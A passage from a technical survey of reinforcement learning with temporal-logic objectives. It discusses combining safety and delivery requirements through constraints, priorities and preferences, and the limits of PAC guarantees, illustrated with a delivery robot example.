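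Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with two older ones, by Hahn and colleagues and by Bozkurt and colleagues. To test training in a single lifetime, without restarting episodes, they drew 200 random parameter settings per method and model and trained each for 10 million steps. On many of the models, no setting of the older methods ever produced a policy that satisfied the formula, whereas on every model at least some settings of the new method satisfied it with probability 1. They then tuned all three methods by hand and let the older two restart episodes. The new method was the fastest on three of ten models, needing 1 second on one small grid where the others took 10 and 20. On the two models with more than 1,000 states, it took between 1.5 and 5 times as long as the others. Avoiding resets can therefore slow training on larger problems, and a designer who can restart episodes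 has little reason to accept the delay. The same paper extends the method to agents that also maximise an ordinary reward.

### Deadlines and expiring operators

Another option is to change the requirement so that finite data provide more evidence about whether it holds. "Dock at least once in every 50 steps" is a safety property, so shields can enforce it, though this requires an automaton that counts to 50. But if every policy carries a small constant risk of violation, for example from a blocked lift, then every policy satisfies the rule with probability 0, as with G ¬spill, and the learner has no basis for preferring one policy to another. Limiting the rule to the next 10,000 steps makes it finitary, so policies can again differ in their probability of satisfying it.

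*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) replaces fixed deadlines with random ones. In geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), each temporal operator has a timer that expires with a constant probability at every step. "Always" means "until the timer expires", and "eventually" means "before the timer expires". The timers need no counters, so the automaton stays small.

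One of their examples shows that a penalty of any size can fail. In one corridor, the robot always spills once before it delivers. In another, it delivers cleanly with probability 1 − p, but with probability p it gets stuck and spills forever. Only the second corridor can satisfy (¬spill) U goal. With γ = 0.8, a reward of 1 for the delivery and p = 0.1, the learner chooses the second corridor if the penalty per spill is above 0.16. Once p reaches 0.2, no penalty makes the learner choose it, because the expected discounted penalty for the endless spills is then at least as large as the penalty for the single spill. An automaton that records the first spill is enough to solve this, with or without timers.

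The timers deal with the extreme sensitivity of LTL to small probabilities. Let the robot spill with probability p at each step, and let the timer of "always" expire with probability e. Checking the timer before each move, the probability V that the robot gets through without a spill satisfies

V = e + (1 − e)(1 − p)V, so V = e / (e + (1 − e)p).

With e = 0.001, V is 1 for p = 0, about 0.999 for p = 0.000001 and about 0.5 for p = 0.001. The probability of satisfying G ¬spill is 1 in the first case but 0 in the other two. A learner can estimate V well from an approximate p, but it cannot determine from any fixed number of trials whether p is exactly 0.

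For "eventually", the timer is equivalent to a discount. A delivery after T steps happens before the timer runs out with probability (1 − e)ᵀ, which is the discounted reward for reaching the goal with γ = 1 − e. With e = 0.01, the robot therefore prefers the risky shortcut to the lift that comes once in a thousand steps. This is the correct choice under GLTL, because the formula is now satisfied only if the delivery happens before the timer runs out. But if the designer meant F goal, the robot still fails half the time.

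Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, identify uniform continuity as the property that makes such objectives easier to learn. An objective is *uniformly continuous* if, for every tolerance ε, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs that agree for their first H steps have scores within ε of each other. They prove that every uniformly continuous objective has a PAC guarantee, and that GLTL, discounted reward machines and Bozkurt and colleagues' reward are all uniformly continuous.

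With γ = 0.99999, for example, two runs that agree for about 460,000 steps differ by at most 0.01 under the two-discount reward. Eventual discounting has no such horizon, because two runs can agree for any number of steps without docking, and then one keeps docking forever and scores 1 while the other never docks and scores 0. The discount between visits makes the two-discount reward learnable, but it also made that reward undervalue the robot that docked every 2,000 steps.

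## Combining requirements as constraints, priorities and preferences

Most robots have to meet several requirements at once, and how the designer combines them determines what the robot does when they conflict. Suppose the delivery robot should satisfy both G ¬spill ("safe") and F goal ("deliver"), and has three routes to the desk. The ramp always gets it there but sometimes causes a spill. The corridor causes spills less often, but the robot occasionally gets stuck in it. The lift never causes a spill but often breaks down permanently.

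| Route | Clean delivery | Delivery with a spill | No delivery, no spill | Spill, no delivery | Pr(safe) | Pr(deliver) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Corridor | 0.90 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Lift | 0.70 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Five common ways of combining the requirements lead to different choices:

| Combination | Optimisation problem | Robot's choice |
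|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | maximise Pr(safe ∧ deliver) | corridor |
| Threshold | maximise Pr(deliver) subject to Pr(safe) ≥ 0.97 | corridor or lift, by a coin toss |
| Strict priority | among policies with the highest Pr(safe), maximise Pr(deliver) | lift |
| Weighted sum | maximise w · Pr(safe) + (1 − w) · Pr(deliver) | ramp for w below 0.5, lift for w above 0.77, corridor in between |
| Partial order | find the policies that no other policy dominates | all three routes remain |

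A conjunction suits requirements that are useful only when all of them are met. It needs no new method, because it is itself an LTL formula with its own automaton. However, it scores all failures the same, so a robot that always spills on the way to the desk and one that never leaves the hall both score 0. If the requirements cannot all be met, every policy scores 0 and the learner has no basis for choosing between them. For example, F G dock and G F goal conflict when the desk is not at the dock.

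A threshold works well when the owner can say how much risk is acceptable. Only the lift meets the required safety probability of 0.97 by itself. But a robot that tosses a coin before setting out to choose between the corridor and the lift is also safe with probability 0.97, and it delivers with probability 0.80, compared with 0.70 if it always takes the lift.

A strict priority is appropriate when no gain in one requirement can make up for a loss in the other. Any difference in the higher-priority requirement, however small, decides the ranking, so a fourth route that always delivers and is safe with probability 0.9999 would still rank below the lift. A learner would need many thousands of trials to detect that difference.

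With a weighted sum, the owner chooses how much delivery to trade for safety. At w = 0.6, one percentage point of safety is worth 1.5 points of delivery. No weight makes the coin toss the only best policy. At w ≈ 0.77, it ties with both routes it mixes, so an algorithm may return either route instead.

A partial order suits owners who consider some outcomes incomparable, such as making a delivery with a spill and making no delivery and no spill. It can rule out bad policies but may leave several candidates.

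### A threshold on a recurrence property

Thresholds also work for requirements that never end. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, study the problem

maximise Pr(π visits T infinitely often) subject to Pr(π visits C infinitely often) ≥ q,

where T and C are sets of states. For example, a robot could maximise the probability of delivering again and again while returning to its dock forever with probability at least 0.9. The problem includes reaching and avoiding as special cases. If the robot can never leave T, visiting T infinitely often means reaching it. If C contains every state except some unsafe ones that the robot can never leave, visiting C infinitely often means avoiding the unsafe states.

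The best policy can take an unusual form, as one of their examples shows. In a version with a robot, it starts in a hall, where it can wait or take a steep ramp. The ramp leads with equal probability to a delivery or a spill, either of which ends the run. The robot should maximise the probability of a delivery while avoiding spills with probability at least 0.9.

1. Let x be the probability that the robot ever takes the ramp. It then delivers with probability x/2 and spills with probability x/2.
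2. The constraint requires x/2 ≤ 0.1, so the best value is x = 0.2, and the robot delivers with probability 0.1.
3. A stationary policy takes the ramp with the same probability p at every step. After t steps, the robot is still in the hall with probability (1 − p)ᵗ.
4. If p = 0, the robot never leaves, so x = 0. If p is positive, (1 − p)ᵗ tends to 0, so x = 1. Even with p = 0.01, the probability of having left exceeds 0.2 after 23 steps.

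No stationary policy therefore gives x = 0.2, but a *mixture* does. Before the run, the robot randomly chooses either to wait forever (with probability 0.8) or to take the ramp at once (with probability 0.2).

Under a discounted constraint, a stationary policy could appear to meet the limit. If γ = 0.99 and a robot takes the ramp with probability 0.0025 at each step, its discounted probability of leaving is about 0.2, even though it always leaves eventually and spills half the time.

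The mixture meets the constraint only on average over all runs. Once the draw selects the ramp, the risk in that run is 50 per cent. An owner who objects to this needs a limit on the risk of individual actions, such as a shield with a fixed threshold.

### Which policies are sufficient

Mixing deterministic stationary policies is not always enough. Suppose the hall lies between the dock and the desk, and the robot should maximise the probability of G F goal while satisfying G F dock with probability at least 0.9. A deterministic stationary policy always turns the same way in the hall, so it satisfies only one of the two formulas. A mixture of such policies must go to the dock in at least 90 per cent of runs, so it satisfies G F goal in at most 10 per cent. A robot that alternates between the dock and the desk satisfies both formulas with probability 1, as does one that chooses between them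 at random each time it is in the hall.

Wagner and colleagues proved that whenever some policy meets the constraint, a mixture of two randomised stationary policies is optimal. If the state includes one extra bit recording which of the two sets the robot visited last, a mixture of two deterministic policies is enough. The table shows which kinds of stationary policy always include an optimal one.

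| Problem | One deterministic | One randomised | Mixture of deterministic | Mixture of randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Discounted reward and constraint | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Reach one set, with a threshold for reaching another | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Reach one set, with a threshold for avoiding another | no | no | yes | yes |
| Average reward and constraint | no | no | yes | yes |
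| Constrained recurrence | no | no | with one extra bit | yes |

The proof merges each maximal end component into a single state, as in the methods for reachability. A robot that moves at random inside a component visits every state in it infinitely often, so the only decision is whether to stay and, if not, which exit to take. Staying leads to one of four final states, depending on whether the component contains states of T, of C, of both or of neither. This turns the problem into one of reaching final states.

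Two policies are enough because there is only one constraint. If every policy is plotted as a point, with its two probabilities as coordinates, the points for the merged problem fill a polygon whose corners are deterministic policies. The best point that meets the threshold lies at a corner or on an edge between two corners. The coin toss between the corridor and the lift lies on such an edge.

A learner can use the same reduction once it has identified the end components from samples. The learned policy may fall short of the threshold by up to a chosen error ε, so a designer who needs 0.90 and allows ε = 0.01 should set the threshold to 0.91. Wagner and colleagues leave multiple constraints and general omega-regular requirements to future work.

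### Maximising reward under an LTL constraint

Sometimes only one requirement is a formula and the other is an ordinary reward, for instance for saving energy. Voloshin and others studied a version of this problem in 2022, in which the agent minimises a cost while satisfying an omega-regular requirement with the highest possible probability. Their approach covered only discrete state spaces. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024), in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, extend the idea to continuous states and actions. Their problem is to

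maximise R(π) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ] over the policies with the highest Pr(π ⊨ φ).

They call φ a constraint, but the problem has the form of a strict priority, with the formula first and the reward second.

They replace the satisfaction probability with V(π), the value under eventual discounting, and train the agent to maximise R(π) + λV(π). This is a weighted sum, but a large enough λ makes it act as a strict priority:

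1. Suppose that every policy that does not maximise V falls short of the maximum by more than some gap ε.
2. If each reward lies between R_min and R_max, the total discounted rewards of two policies differ by at most (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ).
3. If λ exceeds (R_max − R_min)/(ε(1 − γ)), no gain in reward can make up for a loss in V.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.5, λ must exceed 200. The assumption of a gap is restrictive, because a randomised policy that takes the wrong route once in a million runs has almost the highest V, so there may be no gap. Shah and colleagues note that the assumption is sufficient but not necessary, and in practice they tune λ by hand.

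Sparse rewards cause another difficulty. In one of their environments, an agent must repeatedly visit a red, a yellow and a green region and never enter a blue one. It also earns a reward of 1 each time it visits one of several small purple regions. The formula gives no reward until the agent has visited the red, yellow and green regions, whereas purple regions give a reward immediately. An agent trained on the plain sum of the two rewards learned to collect the purple rewards and ignored the formula.

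Their remedy, CyclER, rewards progress through the automaton:

1. Before training, the program lists the paths from the automaton's initial state to an accepting state, and the cycles that lead from accepting states back to accepting states. It leaves out those with unnecessary loops.
2. After each episode, it checks how far the agent got along each path or cycle.
3. It bases the rewards on the one along which the agent got furthest.

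Choosing a cycle in advance is risky because the environment may make that cycle impossible. For example, one cycle in this automaton requires the agent to be in the yellow and green regions at once, but the regions do not overlap. In three continuous control domains, agents trained with both CyclER and the ordinary reward were better at finding policies that satisfy the formula and earn high rewards than agents trained with existing shaping methods. Varying λ showed a trade-off between satisfying the formula and earning reward, which became milder once λ was large enough for the agent to learn to satisfy the formula.

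### Strict priorities

A strict priority order is also called *lexicographic* because it works like alphabetical order, with later objectives mattering only when earlier ones tie. Kazemi and colleagues use a two-state example to show that the best policy for such an order can require infinite memory. Suppose the robot's first priority is G F dock and its second is the highest average reward. It earns 1 for each step it stays at a sorting table and nothing for travelling to the dock and back, which takes one step each way.

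If the robot stays at the table for k steps between visits to the dock, its average reward is k/(k + 2), which is about 0.83 for k = 10 and 0.99 for k = 198. Every finite-memory policy that satisfies G F dock with probability 1 spends some fixed fraction f > 0 of its time at the dock in the long run, so its average reward is at most 1 − f. If the robot instead stays at the table for one step, then two, then three and so on, it still docks infinitely often, but the visits become so rare that its average reward tends to 1, the maximum. This policy needs unlimited memory to count the steps.

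Few owners would want this optimal robot, since its battery has to last longer after each visit to the dock. A deadline such as "dock at least once in every 50 steps" would rule out this behavior.

For absolute liveness properties in communicating environments, Kazemi and colleagues give a reward machine that comes as close to the maximum as desired. It adds one bit to the automaton state:

- While the bit is 0, the agent earns the ordinary reward. At each step, the bit changes to 1 with a small probability β.
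- While the bit is 1, a penalty makes even the best reward lower than the worst one available when the bit is 0. The bit returns to 0 when the agent takes an accepting transition.
- The agent can also reset the automaton or the bit, at a large cost.

The robot therefore spends most of its time sorting and occasionally has to visit the dock. For any ε, if β is small enough and the reset penalty is large enough for that β, every optimal positional policy on the product satisfies the property with the highest possible probability and has an average reward within ε of the best possible. If no policy can satisfy the property, the agent maximises the reward. A second theorem shows that lowering β towards 0 over time, after training, turns the learned policy into an exactly optimal one with infinite memory.

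On seven small case studies with 2 to 28 states, the learned policies satisfied the property with probability 1 after at most two seconds of training. Their average rewards were within 0.004 of the optimum in six cases and 0.1 below it in the seventh. The policy for the two-state example earned 0.999, but the listed default of β = 0.05 would send the robot to the dock about once in 22 steps and limit its average reward to about 0.91, so the reported figure presumably comes from a policy with a lower β.

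### Priorities between outcomes

Priorities can also rank the outcomes of single runs. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Rahmani and Fu, 2023) adds two connectives to LTLf. *Ordered disjunction* means "the first if possible, otherwise the second". *Prioritised conjunction* joins two such choices and makes the first more important.

Suppose the robot should deliver to the desk or, failing that, to a locker. With lower priority, it should finish at the dock or, failing that, in the hall. There are four acceptable outcomes, ranked from 1 (best) to 4. An outcome of rank k has a dissatisfaction score of k/5, and any other outcome has a score of 1.

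| Outcome | Rank | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Desk, then dock | 1 | 0.2 |
| Desk, then hall | 2 | 0.4 |
| Locker, then dock | 3 | 0.6 |
| Locker, then hall | 4 | 0.8 |

The language ranks single runs lexicographically, but it does not rank policies that way. The program finds a policy with the lowest expected score, and averaging the scores turns the priorities into a weighted sum. For example, a robot that always delivers to the desk and finishes in the hall scores 0.4. A robot that always finishes at the dock, but uses the locker 30 per cent of the time, scores 0.7 · 0.2 + 0.3 · 0.6 = 0.32, so the program selects it. A strict priority would select the robot that always reaches the desk.

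### Preferences with incomparable outcomes

With all the orders so far, any two outcomes can be compared. *Probabilistic Planning with Partially Ordered Preferences over Temporal Goals* (Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) drops this assumption, because an agent may have to act before it knows all of its user's preferences, and some outcomes may have no common measure.

A *preference automaton* is a DFA with a preference graph in place of accepting states. The graph divides the automaton's states into classes and records which classes are better than others. To compare two finite traces, we run the automaton on each and compare the classes of the states it ends in. One trace may be better than the other, or the two may be equally good or incomparable.

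Four automaton states record whether the delivery robot has spilled and whether it has delivered. Delivering without a spill is best, and spilling without delivering is worst. The owner declines to compare the other two outcomes, delivering with a spill and neither delivering nor spilling.

Comparing policies means comparing probability distributions over these outcomes. In the *weak-stochastic order*, one policy dominates another if, for every outcome x, it is at least as likely to produce an outcome as good as x or better, and for some x it is strictly more likely. Here the comparison depends on the probabilities of a clean delivery, any delivery, and no spill.

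| Route | Clean delivery | Any delivery | No spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Corridor | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Lift | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Yard | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The corridor dominates a fourth route through the yard, because it is better in every column. None of the other three dominates another.

This order can favor a policy that produces the worst outcome more often. Suppose one policy produces the best and worst outcomes with probability 0.5 each, and another produces the two middle outcomes with probability 0.5 each. Both deliver half the time and avoid spills half the time, but only the first ever achieves a clean delivery, so it dominates. A stricter order that also compared the probabilities of avoiding the worst outcome would leave the two policies incomparable. *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments* (2024) uses three stochastic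 orders to rank policies and gives a procedure for constructing the automaton from a partial order on LTLf formulas.

### Choosing among the remaining policies

To find non-dominated policies, Rahmani and colleagues treat each probability in the comparison as a separate objective. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy improves one objective without making another worse, and they prove that every Pareto-optimal policy is non-dominated. A simple way to find such policies is to maximise a weighted sum of the objectives, with all weights positive.

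The test case is a robot bee that pollinates a garden on a battery that lasts 12 steps, while rain and a bird interrupt it. The best outcome is to pollinate tulips first and then another kind of flower. Two outcomes, "tulips only" and "two kinds, starting with daisies or orchids", are worse and incomparable with each other. The program computed 100 policies from random weights, and none dominated another. One policy achieved the best outcome with probability 0.24 and "tulips only" with probability 0.74. Another never achieved the best outcome but always pollinated two kinds of flower, starting with daisies or orchids.

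The owner's preferences do not determine which of these policies to choose, so someone has to choose the weights. The weights are a poor description of what the owner wants, because their effect depends on how reliably the bee moves. With equal weights, the bee ended with "tulips only" 70 per cent of the time. When each movement went in the intended direction with a probability of only 0.7, the same weights led it to start with daisies or orchids and pollinate two kinds 82 per cent of the time.

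Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu (2025), in *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives*, instead choose strategies by their worst possible outcome, in a game against an opponent with the opposite preferences. They give rank 0 to outcomes with nothing better, remove them, give rank 1 to those with nothing better among the rest, and so on. The ranks lose some information, since incomparable outcomes can share a rank, but they are enough to find a strategy that guarantees the best worst case. If both players are risk-averse and use such strategies, neither can gain by switching.

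Under this criterion, the delivery robot avoids the corridor, even though the corridor has the highest probability of a clean delivery. The corridor sometimes leads to a spill without a delivery, the only outcome of rank 2, while the worst outcomes of the ramp and the lift have rank 1. Worst-case reasoning is suitable when an opponent looks for weaknesses, but it can be too cautious when outcomes depend only on chance. It would rule out the corridor even if a spill without a delivery occurred once in a million runs.

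### Learning preferences from comparisons

Most users find it difficult to write a preference automaton by hand. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, learn one from a user's comparisons of pairs of finite traces. For each pair, the user states that one is better, that they are equally good, or that they are incomparable. Most methods of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which train agents on people's judgements of the agents' behaviour, assume that a single reward function can represent the preferences, which excludes incomparable outcomes.

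Finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of answers is hard in general: deciding whether one with at most k states exists is NP-complete. The algorithm therefore proceeds step by step:

1. It groups the traces that the answers imply are equally good, and works out the order between the groups.
2. It builds a tree with one state for every beginning of a trace in the data.
3. It tries to merge each state with earlier ones. It rejects a merger if this would force traces from different groups to end in the same state.

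The algorithm recovers the smallest automaton for the user's true preferences in polynomial time if the data cover every transition, distinguish every pair of states, include a trace that ends in each state, and determine the relation between all the traces used.

Rahmani and Fu tested this on the garden preferences, whose automaton has six states. They generated ten random samples of each size. The table shows how many of the ten led to the correct automaton.

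| Traces in the sample | Each compared with a third of the others | Each compared with half of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 200 | 6 | 9 |
| 400 | 4 | 10 |
| 700 | 9 | 10 |

The algorithm is fast, taking 40 seconds on average for the largest samples, but it needs far more answers than a person could give. With 200 traces, comparing each with half of the others requires at least 10,000 different pairs. The simulated answers also contained no mistakes, whereas people contradict themselves. The results support using the method when software can generate reliable comparisons. A practical version for human users would need carefully chosen questions and a way to tolerate errors.

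### Preferences over infinite traces

Most of this work on preferences uses finite traces, because a preference automaton evaluates a trace by its last state and an infinite trace has none. In 2022, Rahmani and colleagues named recurrence properties as a direction for future work.

*Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (Kulkarni and Fu, 2022) allows incomplete preferences over infinite traces, but only between co-safety goals. A finite automaton can record which of these goals the agent has achieved. If a trace satisfies several goals, only the most preferred count. The method looks for opportunities to reach a better outcome than the current one, either with positive probability or with probability 1. It does not maximise the probability of an improvement, so a chance of 1 per cent counts the same as one of 99 per cent.

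For goals that never end, existing work mostly uses strict priorities, as in Kazemi and colleagues' method. Wagner and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by Hahn and others on learning several objectives in lexicographic order, which covers omega-regular goals. Partial orders over recurrence goals may also be feasible, because the final states in Wagner and colleagues' merged model record which of these goals a robot satisfies by staying where it is. A preference graph could rank those states as it ranks the last states of finite traces.

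## What can be guaranteed after finite training

Most of the guarantees for learning methods so far hold only in the limit, or for parameter values that depend on the unknown environment. A designer who has to stop training needs a guarantee that, after a known number of samples, the policy is probably close to the best one.

The standard guarantee after finite training is "probably approximately correct" (PAC). The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. An algorithm has a PAC guarantee for an objective if, after some finite number of samples N, the learned policy's value is within ε of the best possible value with probability at least 1 − δ. The same N must work for every MDP with the same numbers of states and actions. N can depend on those numbers, ε, δ and the formula, but not on the transition probabilities, because they are not known in advance.

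Algorithms with PAC guarantees exist for discounted rewards. For LTL, Yang and colleagues proved in 2021 that such an algorithm exists exactly when the formula is finitary, meaning that there is a fixed H for which the first H steps always decide whether the formula holds. No algorithm therefore has a PAC guarantee for F goal, G ¬spill or G F dock. This is true even if the learner can use a simulator to try any action in any state, so better exploration would not provide the guarantee.

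### Two buildings that look the same

The proof uses two MDPs that a learner cannot tell apart in time. In a robot version, the robot stands in a hall and must press one of two buttons at every step. Each press opens a door with probability p and otherwise does nothing. In the first building, the left button's door leads to the desk, where the robot delivers, and the right button's door leads to a doorstep, where it spills. In the second building, the buttons are swapped. Once through a door, the robot stays there. The requirement is F goal.

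1. Under any policy, the robot leaves the hall eventually with probability 1. The press that opens a door leads to a delivery in one building and a spill in the other, so the policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two buildings add up to 1.
2. The best policy in each building delivers with probability 1. If ε is below 0.5, no policy can be within ε of the best in both buildings.
3. Samples in which no door opens are equally likely in both buildings. A learner that has seen only such samples has at most an even chance of producing a near-optimal policy in at least one of the buildings.
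4. The probability that no door opens in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. In one of the buildings, the learner therefore fails with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ / 2. Keeping this at or below δ requires N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

If p is one in a million, the chance that a door opens in 10,000 trials is only about 1 per cent. If none opens, the learner has to guess. Reducing the failure probability to 0.05 takes at least 2.3 million trials, or 2.3 billion if p is one in a billion. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of trials N is enough for every building.

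The same proof works for G ¬spill, because in these buildings the robot delivers if and only if it never spills, so both formulas hold on the same runs. The learner has to know which button causes a spill, and it gets no evidence about this until a door opens. Safety is therefore no easier to learn here, even though every violation is visible when it happens.

A deadline removes the problem. With p at one in a million, the best policy delivers within 100 steps with probability about 0.0001, so choosing the wrong button lowers the probability of delivery by at most that much. The probability that the wrong button causes a spill within 100 steps is also about 0.0001. To prove that every finitary formula has a PAC guarantee, Yang and colleagues turn the formula into a reward over a fixed number of steps and apply a known algorithm for such rewards.

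### Extending the proof to other formulas

For the remaining formulas, Yang and colleagues look for *uncommittable* traces. A satisfying trace is uncommittable if it ends in a repeating pattern and some fixed continuation would turn it into a violation after any number of repetitions. For G F dock, one such trace is "docked at every step", because the robot can leave for good at any time. The two MDPs for this formula have one dock in the hall and another behind only one of the two doors. The robot satisfies G F dock exactly when it goes through the door to the second dock, so the proof for F goal applies.

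A violating trace is also uncommittable if every finite prefix of it can be continued into a satisfying trace. Every formula that is not a co-safety property has an uncommittable satisfying trace, and every formula that is not a safety property has an uncommittable violating trace. A formula with neither kind of trace is both a safety and a co-safety property, and is therefore finitary.

Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms in these buildings, including those of Sadigh, Hahn and Bozkurt and their colleagues. They used five values of p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples, with ε set to 0.1. For each p, the chance of learning a near-optimal policy rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but small values of p required many more samples. The proof's lower bound on the number of samples needed for a 90 per cent chance of success rises from 16 at p = 0.1 to about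 1,600 at p = 0.001. Someone who does not know p therefore cannot tell whether a given number of samples was enough.

### Small errors in the probabilities

Alur and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a lack of *robustness*. An objective is robust if the best policy for a sufficiently accurate model of the environment is nearly the best in the environment itself. Discounted reward is robust in this sense, but safety is not. Littman and colleagues showed this in 2017, and Alur and colleagues give a modified example.

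Suppose a robot can wait in a hall, which is perfectly safe, or cross a ramp, which always causes a spill. The robot should wait, which satisfies G ¬spill with probability 1. Suppose also that the learner's model has two small errors. In the model, each step of waiting causes a spill with probability 0.000001, and crossing the ramp leads to a permanently safe place with the same probability. Waiting forever in this model eventually causes a spill with probability 1, so the best policy is to cross at once. That policy avoids a spill with probability 0.000001 in the model, but it always causes one in the real building.

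The error barely changes the expected discounted return. With a reward of 1 for each step before the first spill and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, it lowers the value of waiting by about 0.01 per cent, and waiting remains the best policy in the model.

Alur and colleagues also prove that no robust translation into discounted rewards exists for safety properties. A translation is robust if every policy whose reward is close enough to the best possible also has close to the best satisfaction probability. The result holds even if the translation may modify the environment, as long as each step of the modified environment uses at most a fixed number of real steps. They leave open whether a translation without that limit could be robust.

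Their own impossibility theorem for PAC learning covers algorithms that never stop. Such an algorithm outputs a new policy after every step, and the guarantee would be that, with high probability, at most N of all these policies are not near-optimal. Suppose the robot can stay in a hall or move permanently to a storeroom, and there are two possible buildings. In one building, each step in the storeroom carries a tiny risk of a spill. In the other, each step in the hall carries that risk.

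Let N be 10,000 and consider the first 20,001 policies. If the risk is below about five in a million, the learner most likely sees no spill while producing them, so its data are the same in both buildings. The guarantee would then require more than half of these policies to be near-optimal in each building, so at least one would have to be near-optimal in both. That is impossible because the robot must avoid a different room in each.

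### Objectives with a built-in horizon

Yang and colleagues proved in 2023 that every uniformly continuous objective has a PAC guarantee, because late steps barely affect its score. The score of an LTL formula is either 0 or 1, so it is uniformly continuous only if the first H steps always decide the formula, for some fixed H. Among LTL formulas, exactly the finitary ones are therefore uniformly continuous. For objectives in general, uniform continuity is sufficient for a PAC guarantee but not necessary.

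The proof reduces the objective to a reward over finitely many steps.

1. Find a horizon H after which the score can change by at most ε/3.
2. Replace the score with one that reads only the first H steps and assumes a fixed continuation. The new score is always within ε/3 of the original.
3. Treat every history of up to H steps as a state of its own, give the new score as a reward at step H, and learn a policy within ε/3 of the best one.

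The resulting policy is within ε of the best for the original score, because the error from step 2 counts twice, once for the learned policy and once for the best one. (The paper uses ε/2 in place of ε/3, which is slightly too large.)

A program can find the H that this procedure needs if the objective is *computable*, meaning that a program can approximate the score of any infinite trace to any accuracy after reading finitely many steps. A reward machine with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1 qualifies, since all rewards after the first 917 steps together add less than 0.01 to the score. In the proof for Littman and colleagues' logic with expiring operators, H is based on how long it takes for all timers to expire at the same step. For a formula with two timers that each expire with probability 0.01 per step, this gives a horizon of about 46,000 steps for ε = 0.01.

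The theorem guarantees that a finite number of samples is enough, but not that the number is practical. With only ten state–action pairs, there are 10⁹¹⁷ histories of 917 steps. Much more efficient algorithms exist for discounted rewards, but for a new objective the general theorem may be the only guarantee available.

The hall with two buttons shows how a discounted reward can be learnable when the formula is not. If p is one in a million and the robot earns 1 for a delivery with γ = 0.99, pressing the correct button forever has an expected discounted reward of about 0.0001, and pressing the wrong one has 0. Both policies are near-optimal with a tolerance of 0.01, so the learner can meet its guarantee without knowing which button is correct. Because the guarantee covers only the reward, it allows the learner to return either the policy that delivers with probability 1 or the one that always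 spills.

Yang and colleagues say their proof strategy also works for the reachability scheme of Hahn and colleagues, in which each accepting transition has a small probability of leading to a target. This cannot be right for the scheme as defined, which has no discounting. If the door to the desk leads to endless accepting transitions and the other door leads to none, the two outcomes score 1 and 0, however long the robot waits in the hall. The two-building proof then rules out a PAC guarantee.

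### Knowledge that restores a guarantee

A PAC guarantee becomes possible again if the designer knows something that limits how rare or how slow the decisive events can be.

The most common assumption is a known lower bound p_min on every non-zero transition probability. Ashok and colleagues gave a PAC algorithm for reachability under this assumption. Samples cannot confirm the bound. Someone who wrote the simulator may be able to read p_min from the code, but for a physical robot the bound is a matter of judgement.

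Even with p_min, some guarantees are expensive. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) considers a fixed policy that reaches its goal with probability 1 from every state, and learns a certificate of this based on the expected time to reach the goal. The number of samples is polynomial in

2D · (2 / p_min)ᴰ,

where D is the largest distance from any state to the goal. With p_min = 0.1, this quantity is 32 million for D = 5 and about 2 × 10¹⁴ for D = 10. The learner does not know D either, and the only bound available in advance is the number of states minus one.

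Deciding whether a fixed policy reaches the goal with probability 1 takes far fewer samples than learning the certificate, because the answer depends only on which transitions are possible. If each possible transition has probability at least p_min = 0.1 and there are at most 1,000 of them, 94 samples of each state–action pair are enough to observe them all with at least 95 per cent confidence.

Other guarantees replace p_min with a bound on time. Wagner and colleagues report a 2024 result by Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi that bounds the total number of samples for recurrence by about |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴. Here T is a mixing time, which measures how long a policy must run before its long-run behaviour shows. The algorithm in that result learns from ordinary runs and does not need a simulator that can start in any state. With 100 states, 4 actions, T = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 4 × 10¹⁹ samples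 before constants and logarithms, so it is mainly of theoretical interest.

For reachability, Palasamudram and colleagues mention a 2024 result by Svoboda and others that uses the "expected conditional distance", which is roughly the average number of steps to the goal in successful runs. A designer who knows that this distance is at most 1,000 can rule out the building whose doors open once in a million presses.

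A designer may also know the structure of the environment, meaning which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The designer can then find every state from which some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1 without sampling, but the structure is not always enough to find the best policy. Suppose each button can open either door, but the left button usually opens the door to the desk and the right button usually opens the door to the doorstep. Swapping the buttons would leave the structure unchanged, so the learner still has to wait for doors to open to find out which button usually leads where.

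If the designer knows a range for each transition probability, a program can compute a guarantee directly. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for any omega-regular property. It finds the policy with the highest satisfaction probability against an adversary who chooses the transition probabilities from these ranges, and it computes that probability exactly. The algorithm scaled much better than an explicit translation into a game on two of three benchmarks. On the third, where each action has few outcomes, the translation was faster.

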